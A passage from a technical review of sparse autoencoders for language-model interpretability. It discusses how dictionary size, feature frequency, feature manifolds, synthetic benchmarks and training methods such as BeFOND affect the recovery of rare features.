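The guarantee is weak. Under a power law with α above 1, it covers roughly the m^(1−1/α) most common features. Ignoring the constant factor, a dictionary of 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover about 360 features if α is 2, but only seven if α is 1.2. With α = 1 and ten times as many features as latents, the omitted features together occur 2.3 times as often as the most common feature, so the guarantee covers nothing. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their autoencoders recovered far more features in simulations than it guarantees. The principle is more useful for predicting the pattern of recovery than for estimating how many features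 a dictionary contains.

### Persistence across dictionary sizes

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts such as questions and their answers. The number of active latents rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128.

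They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could match only one latent in the other dictionary. A latent persists if it has a match in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latents persisted for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model. When they matched latents by the texts that activated them instead of by direction, 60% and 66% persisted. When the 4,096-latent dictionaries also used 128 active latents, 59% and 64% of directions persisted.

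These percentages are easier to judge when compared with the match between two dictionaries of the same size trained with different random seeds. The table shows both for the Gemini model.

| Latents | Matched in a run with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

With 32,768 latents, persistence is close to the match between seeds, so using a larger dictionary changes little more than using a new seed does. This test is easier than the one for small dictionaries because only two of the trained sizes are larger. With 512 latents, many directions recur across seeds but are missing from at least one larger dictionary, so recurrence across seeds is not enough to show that a latent corresponds to a single feature.

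Peng and colleagues explain such latents as mixtures of related features, which a small dictionary stores together because space is limited. For example, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the *Transformers* franchise. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

Persistent latents also tended to be more frequent. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. This fits the recovery principle, but rare latents get less training, so their directions may vary from run to run even if they correspond to real features.

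### Persistence across training data

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four subsets, such as the sources built from Wikipedia and those that were not. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another of these datasets. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%.

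A perfect score was unlikely because even dictionaries trained on the same data differ between seeds. Some of the collections also overlap, which makes matches easier, so the pairs with no shared sources are more informative. In those pairs, a latent with a match was more frequent than one without a match 84% to 93% of the time. A latent's frequency here is the lower of its frequencies in the two collections.

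Each comparison used the same embedding model, so the differences between the dictionaries' contents came from the autoencoders and their data. This suggests that some concepts were missing from Claude's dictionaries because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of them, regardless of how well the model represented them.

### General features that disappear and return

Latents also split in the dictionaries trained on Claude. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Continued splitting would make general features disappear as dictionaries grew, but Peng and colleagues predict that these features eventually return.

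They illustrate this with features for pets, cats and dogs, where the pet feature is active whenever the cat or dog feature is. If an autoencoder has one latent for this family, that latent is a blend that fires on both animals. If it has two, the best choice is one latent for "pet and cat" and another for "pet and dog", so no latent fires on both. With three, it can represent each feature separately.

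The third latent improves the reconstruction only if the strength of the pet feature varies independently of the other two. Using it also requires two active latents on each input instead of one. An autoencoder with a tight limit on active latents may therefore keep the two combined latents even if its dictionary has room for a third.

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they used half the data to choose the latent that identified it best and the other half to measure that latent's accuracy. At every level of each hierarchy, average accuracy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

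Accuracy on some general categories fell before it rose. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words beginning with "a" fired on three groups of such words.

| Latents | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of these words. But the largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents per text. When Peng and colleagues used 128 active latents at every size, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, so enlarging a dictionary without raising this limit might not bring general latents back.

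They also predict that the penalty on activity in Claude's autoencoders was too strong. If so, a weaker penalty should restore a general San Francisco latent in a large dictionary. This still needs testing on activations for individual tokens, because an embedding summarises a whole text and may have a different number of active features.

### Features that take up many latents

The recovery principle assumes that each feature has a single direction, but some features seem to lie along curves or surfaces, known as feature manifolds. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Michaud and colleagues worked out how such features could leave fewer latents for rarer ones.

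They first trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, are enough to reconstruct every point. More latents can still lower the loss, because training also penalises total activity. Reconstructing a point halfway between two perpendicular latents takes an activity of 0.71 from each, 1.41 in total, while a single latent pointing straight at it needs an activity of only 1. The autoencoders therefore covered the circle with latents that each responded to a short arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

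In a dictionary of N latents, suppose that n_i latents serve feature i. If each latent serves only one feature, and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, the total loss is

the sum over i of p_i L_i(n_i)

where L_i is the loss on feature i when it is present. An ordinary feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features are ordinary, the best dictionary contains the N most common.

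For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls as n_i^(−β). A small β means that each new latent helps only slightly, but that the improvement continues for a long time. One more latent for feature i reduces the loss by about

β p_i n_i^(−β−1)

The best allocation makes this gain equal for all features. The number of latents for feature i is then proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)), or to i^(−α/(1+β)) if frequencies fall as i^(−α).

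If α is below 1 + β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size. If α is above 1 + β, the most common manifolds take up nearly all the new latents, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/α). This happens because frequencies decay so steeply that refining a common feature reduces the loss more than finding the next, much rarer one.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with α = 1.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a small β and all the others ordinary. A dictionary of 100 million latents recovered only 3 million features. The formula gives about the same number for β = 0.05. At that value, the hundred-millionth latent on the manifold reduces the loss as much as the first latent for the feature ranked 2.9 million. Under Zipf's law with α = 1, the same manifold would take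 only about 2% of the latents.

### Which case applies to real models

Neither α nor β is known for the features of a real network. The slopes of latent frequencies in Gemma Scope are 0.57 and 0.74, and Michaud and colleagues infer from these that their parameter is between 0.5 and 0.7. But they define frequency as falling with an exponent of one plus that parameter, so the slopes correspond to α instead. An α below 1 rules the problem out for any positive β. However, if common features had split among many latents, the measured slopes would be flatter than the slopes for the features themselves.

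Their more speculative estimates of α, based on how quickly language models improve with size, are 1.07 and 1.34. The problem would then arise if β were below 0.07 or 0.34, respectively. At β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find 9.6 times as many features if α is 1.07, a shortfall that would hardly be noticeable, and about six times as many if α is 1.34.

The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and for some spheres the loss kept falling until there were at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. This distance corresponds to a feature's strength, which probably varies in real networks. Michaud and colleagues consider this early plateau the best argument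 that manifolds are harmless in practice.

The frequency threshold in Claude cannot settle the question. Without manifolds, the threshold falls as N^(−α), which fits the data if α is about 1. If manifolds absorb most latents, the formulas give a threshold that falls as N^(−(1+β)), whatever α is. With β = 0.05, the threshold would then be 13 times lower in the largest dictionary than in the smallest, compared with 11 times lower without manifolds under Zipf's law (α = 1). The measured curves coincide only roughly, so they are compatible with both predictions.

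### Looking for manifolds in trained dictionaries

If many latents cover one manifold, neighbouring latents should point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for this pattern in Gemma Scope dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined, the neighbours were all dead, so these pairs were not covering a manifold together. In an autoencoder for Inception-v1, an image classifier, many more latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which the training penalty does little to discourage.

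The lack of crowding in Gemma is stronger evidence against finely divided circles than against higher-dimensional manifolds, where directions have more room to spread out. If 10,000 directions are placed at random on a sphere in seven dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between nearest neighbours is only about 0.96, and even spacing lowers it.

Later work started from known manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. They trained five types of autoencoder and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Individual latents responded to limited stretches of a manifold, and these stretches overlapped considerably. For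 years, some latents fired on every year with the same final digit, and others carried information about the decade.

This shows that real autoencoders spread manifolds over more latents than necessary, but not that they lose many rare features as a result. Bhalla and colleagues used dictionaries only 8 and 16 times as wide as the layer. Measuring how a manifold's share of the latents changes over a much wider range of dictionary sizes would be more informative. The share should stay small if α is below 1 + β, and approach a large constant for the most common manifolds if α is above 1 + β.

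Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds are compatible with features that each have one direction. They took 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary and recorded how strongly each fired on the 366 dates of a leap year. The 12 values for each date were enough to reproduce the curved arrangement of the dates in the original embeddings. Eight colour latents did the same for 374 colours. They chose the latents by inspection in both cases, so the examples show that a few latents can be enough but not that this is typical.

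The month latents could be 12 separate features or 12 pieces of a single circular one. Larger dictionaries could help distinguish the two. As the dictionary grows, the month latents should persist if they are separate features, but should split into latents for shorter and shorter parts of the year if they are pieces of a circle.

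## Synthetic tests and training methods for rare features

When an autoencoder trained on Claude's activations has no latent for a London borough, we can't tell whether Claude lacks the feature or the autoencoder missed it. Artificial activations remove this doubt, because the experimenter knows every feature and how often it occurs.

### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates 768-dimensional activation vectors as weighted sums of 16,384 known feature directions. On average, 34 features are active at once. Feature frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, bounded between 0.0005 and 0.4. Most features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of four siblings can be active at a time. Weak random correlations also link the features.

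Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They compared five types, each trained on 200 million vectors:

- Standard SAEs penalise total activity.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest activations in a whole batch, so some inputs get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.
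- Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct the input with their first 128 latents alone, then with the first 512, and so on, which pushes common features into the first latents.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The F1 score measures how well a latent's firing predicts that its feature is present. It is low if the latent misses the feature or fires without it.

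Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them best but recovered features badly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came in between and were nearly equal. Even the best SAE did worse than simple classifiers trained on the correct labels, which reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

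*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does not break the SAE scores down by frequency. It assumes that SAEs of this size learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. This is plausible, but the recovery principle does not guarantee it. An input activates several of the left-out features on average, while even the most common feature is active on only 40% of inputs.

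### The choice of exponent

An exponent of 0.5 is below every slope researchers have measured in SAEs for language models, which range from 0.57 to 1.20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify the Zipfian shape by citing work on words and latents, including Ayonrinde's fit with an exponent of 1, but do not explain why they chose 0.5. Decode Research's *Synthetic Data*, the documentation for the same software, uses an exponent of 1 in its example.

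The number of active features may have influenced the choice. If the most common feature has a frequency of 0.4 and the exponent is exactly 1, the 16,384 frequencies add up to only 4.1. For an average of 34 active features, the most common one would have to occur 3.3 times per input, but it can occur at most once. An offset like the one in Ayonrinde's curve would avoid this problem. With an offset of 6.8, the most common feature would have a frequency of 0.56 and the rarest 0.00027.

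The benchmark's frequencies also fall faster than a power law with its exponent of 0.5. Such a power law falls by a factor of 128 over 16,384 ranks, but the software rescales the curve to fit the maximum and minimum frequencies, which differ by a factor of 800. If the rescaling is linear, the feature at rank 100 is 27 times as frequent as the one at rank 10,000, instead of 10 times.

Sibling features exclude one another, which lowers many frequencies further. The rescaled frequencies add up to 59, and a rough correction for this exclusion brings the total down to 34, the reported number of active features. The ratio between the frequencies at ranks 100 and 10,000 then rises to about 50, equivalent to an exponent of 0.85, which puts the benchmark within the measured range.

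A bigger difference from language models is that the benchmark has no very rare features. Its rarest ones are active on about one input in 2,000, so each appears about 100,000 times during an SAE's training. The smallest dictionary for Claude missed most concepts that occur less than once in a million tokens. An exponent of 1 with the offset would only halve the lowest frequency, so adding many more features would do more to make the test realistic.

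The exponent could still affect the scores of small SAEs. Features beyond the 4,096 most common account for about a quarter of all activity with the benchmark's frequencies, compared with 18% with an exponent of 1 and the offset. Activity from features without a latent acts as noise and also favors latents that mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiplied all frequencies by a common factor and got broadly the same ranking of SAE types, but they did not vary the exponent.

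### Equal and unequal frequencies compared

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared equal with unequal feature frequencies. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs as many latents as features. In one setting, every feature had a frequency of 0.00625. In the other, frequencies ranged from 0.063 down to 0.000003, with about the same number of features in each tenfold range.

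| | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four types recovered almost only the most frequent features. For TopK, rarity alone seems to explain this. If it found the most common 43% of features, the ones it missed supply only 1.4% of all activity, so finding them would barely improve the reconstruction. The rarer half of the features supplies less than 1% of the activity, so these frequencies are not heavy-tailed in the sense used here. Missing the rare features would increase reconstruction error more if the frequencies followed Zipf's law.

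Rarity cannot explain the other three results, because these SAEs missed many features that occur on 1% to 3% of inputs and did even worse when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. Features also interfere with each other more in this setting than in SynthSAEBench. By the earlier approximation, the typical interference is √(20/100), or 0.45 of a feature's strength, compared with √(34/768), or 0.21, in SynthSAEBench.

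### Why rare features are learned slowly

As in the toy model without superposition, plain gradient descent learns the direction of feature i at a speed proportional to its frequency p_i. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, analyse a case in which training already knows which features are active on each input, so it only has to learn their directions. They also freeze Adam's scaling at the value it would have once the directions are correct. At that point the gradients consist only of noise, and their typical size is proportional to √p_i, because there is no gradient when the feature is absent. Adam divides by this size, which leaves a learning speed of

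p_i / √p_i = √p_i

The condition number measures the remaining imbalance. It is the time that the slowest direction needs to reduce its error by a given fraction, divided by the time that the fastest needs. With K features whose frequencies fall as 1/i^α, it is at least K^α for plain gradient descent and K^(α/2) for frozen Adam. For K = 16,384, the lower bounds are:

| | α = 0.5 | Benchmark's limits, 0.4 and 0.0005 | α = 1 |
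|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 128 | 800 | 16,384 |
| Frozen Adam | 11 | 28 | 128 |

The exponent therefore affects training speed. With an exact power law, raising it from 0.5 to 1 makes the guaranteed imbalance under Adam more than ten times as large.

The bound applies to the last stage of learning, when noise dominates the gradients. Early on, each appearance of a feature may pull its latent in much the same direction. The average gradient is then proportional to p_i, and the gradient's typical size is proportional to √(p_i² + p_i/B), where B is the batch size. Adam divides the average by the typical size, so it behaves more like sign descent at this stage. With 1,024 inputs per batch, a feature with a frequency of 0.0005 would move about 60% as fast as a common one. Rare features may therefore make rapid progress at first and become accurate only much later.

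Rare features are slow to learn, and false signals can easily outnumber true ones, as in the toy models. If a latent detects every appearance of a feature that occurs in 0.05% of inputs but also fires by mistake on 0.05% of the remaining inputs, about half of its firings are wrong.

### Correcting for frequency during training

Vafaii and colleagues correct the learning speed with a natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution rather than its weights. For a feature that does not occur together with others, this means dividing the gradient by the feature's frequency. In general, it means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that contains the expected frequencies of all latents and pairs of latents. If this matrix matches the activity the model infers, errors shrink at the same rate in every direction (the condition number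 is 1). During training, the match is only approximate, and the inferred activity is itself an estimate.

BeFOND, the model from Vafaii and colleagues, also replaces the encoder. It starts with a probability that each latent is active and repeatedly revises these probabilities. Latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. In their example, rain or a sprinkler could explain wet grass, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. A standard encoder computes each latent from one fixed projection of the input, and they prove that this cannot give the exact probabilities when directions overlap without being parallel.

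They tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, first with 4,096 latents and then with 16,384, one for each feature. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| | MCC, 4,096 latents | MCC, 16,384 latents | F1 on the rarest quarter, 16,384 latents | Dead latents, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
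| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Repeated inference with Adam | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 or 1 |

The ranking of the older methods is very different at different dictionary sizes. Matching Pursuit is mediocre with 4,096 latents but the best of them with 16,384. One possible reason is that in a small dictionary, some features have no latent, and Matching Pursuit keeps choosing other latents to fit the part of the input that comes from those features. When the dictionary is large enough for every feature to have a latent, less of the input has to be fitted this way.

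Dead latents account for much of the gap between BeFOND and the usual SAEs. Nearly half of JumpReLU's latents were dead, so it could not have represented all the features. Vafaii and colleagues also ran modified versions of three baselines, with measures to revive or protect inactive latents, a different target number of active latents, and other training changes. F1 on the rarest quarter of features rose from 0.30 to 0.59 for BatchTopK, from 0.19 to 0.73 for JumpReLU and from 0.41 to 0.85 for Matryoshka, with one seed each. BeFOND still did better in every fifth of the frequency ranking.

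BeFOND's remaining lead is harder to attribute to the frequency correction, because BeFOND also infers activity differently. The most direct evidence comes from two versions that learn the dictionary with plain gradients, one with BeFOND's inference and one without it. After 1,000 updates, full BeFOND had an MCC of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features. Neither plain-gradient version reached those scores in 100,000 updates. This shows a large advantage over plain gradients, although Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately. The comparison does not show how much the correction adds to Adam. The baseline that combines repeated inference with Adam reached 0.73 on the rarest quarter, but it also differs from BeFOND in other ways.

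The benchmark also suits BeFOND, which treats each feature as either on or off, because the benchmark's features vary little in strength. Their average strengths lie between 4 and 5, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.6, and Vafaii and colleagues switched off the option that makes a child's strength depend on its parent's. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made strengths much more variable, F1 fell for every type of SAE they tested. Running BeFOND on such data would show whether its lead depends on nearly constant strengths.

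On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND's scores improved more with dictionary size than those of BatchTopK and Matryoshka. With 524,288 latents, a classifier that used a single BeFOND latent was right 78.9% of the time on average, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. Vafaii and colleagues do not separate rare from common concepts in these tests, so the improvement may not come from the rare ones. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

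A frequency correction can speed up learning, but it doesn't add examples. In SynthSAEBench, even the rarest features have about 100,000 examples each, so slow learning may well be the main limit. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, an SAE trained on eight billion tokens would see about eight examples, and dividing the gradient by the frequency would also magnify the noise in them.

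### Zipfian quotas

In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE, each latent fires on a fixed number of tokens per batch, chosen as the ones that match it most strongly. The number for the latent at rank i is proportional to 1/(i + β), which is Mandelbrot's version of Zipf's law with the exponent fixed at 1.

For example, if a batch has 1,536 tokens, there are 6,144 latents, and 0.8% of latent-token pairs are active, equal quotas would give every latent about 12 tokens. Zipfian quotas with β = 6.8 would give the first latent about 1,440 tokens, the hundredth 105, and the last about two.

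Ayonrinde reports that Zipfian quotas beat equal ones by more than 10% of model loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. However, the paper gives this comparison in one sentence, without details. Ayonrinde also adds the quotas only during fine-tuning, after training an SAE that can distribute its activity freely. By then, some latents are already common and others rare. If the SAE with equal quotas started from the same point, it could have done worse partly because the quotas disrupted those frequencies.

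The absence of dead latents in Feature Choice SAEs is not evidence of better recovery either, because the quotas force every latent to fire. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear in about one batch in 650. The rarest latent in the example would still have to fire on two tokens in every batch, and nearly all of those tokens would be unrelated to the concept. A quota can therefore keep a latent alive while preventing it from learning a very rare feature.

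### Matching firing rates to features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, started by asking how often a latent should fire to learn a given feature. They generated data in which all features had the same frequency f and adjusted the latents' biases to control their firing rate p. Latents learned single features reliably only when p was within a certain range around f, which they call neuron resonance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their theory gives the range as

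f ≤ p ≤ the smaller of √f and d × f

where d is the number of dimensions. A latent can thus fire more often than its feature occurs and still learn it, but should not fire much less often. The range narrows once d falls below the square root of the number of features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues expect real models to be in this narrow regime because they have many more features than dimensions. However, by their own formula, a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, would need more than 5.3 million features.

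Group Bias Adaptation uses a wide range of target firing rates because the true feature frequencies are unknown. It divides the latents into groups, ten by default, and gives each group a target rate between 10% and 0.01%, evenly spaced on a log scale. The algorithm lowers a latent's bias if the latent fires more often than its target, and raises the bias if the latent almost never fires. Gradient descent trains the other weights but not the biases.

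The evidence for matching is strongest when all features are equally common. The proof that the method recovers every feature assumes equal frequencies and a single target rate, and the number of latents it requires grows exponentially with the number of features active at once. Chen, Sheen and colleagues tested unequal frequencies with 384 features, half common and half rare, though two frequency levels are still far from a power law. Four groups recovered clearly more features than one when the rare half was less than about 30% as frequent as the common half.

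They also trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with six other types of SAE on nine measures. Their SAEs had the highest share of live latents (97%) and the least absorption of general latents by specific ones, but scored slightly below all the others on detecting concepts.

If matching firing rates made latents correspond to the network's own features, different runs should produce the same latents. In SAEs for another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, matching improved agreement between runs consistently but very slightly. With matched firing rates, 0.37% of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a latent from another run, compared with 0.32% for TopK SAEs. Among the 10% of latents that fired most strongly, the figures were 3.7% and 3.2%.

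### Finding the shape or imposing it

The frequency curve of a Feature Choice SAE cannot be evidence for Zipf's law, because Ayonrinde chose the curve in advance. Group Bias Adaptation constrains the frequencies less, since its targets act mainly as upper limits. With 66,000 latents and the default targets, about 1,200 latents would be active on each token if every latent reached its limit. The SAE for Gemma had 309 active, so many latents must have fired less often than their limits allowed. The method's equal-sized groups also do not follow Zipf's law, under which rare latents would greatly outnumber common ones. BeFOND estimates each latent's frequency during training and does not assume a particular curve.

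BeFOND's results show that rare features can be found without a built-in Zipfian shape, at least when each has many examples. Such a shape might still help when examples are scarce, by keeping nearly all the latents from going to common features. But wrong assumptions about frequency can cause a method to miss features. In another test by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, Group Bias Adaptation recovered all 128 features when its targets covered the features' frequency, but only 38% when the targets did not.

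SynthSAEBench can separate the two effects because its software can generate features with equal frequencies as well as power laws with different exponents. An SAE with Zipfian quotas would produce nearly the same frequency curve in every case. If the quotas help find features, this SAE should recover more features than one without quotas when the exponent is near 1, but not when all features are equally common. Any advantage with equal frequencies would have to come from something else, such as keeping every latent in use.
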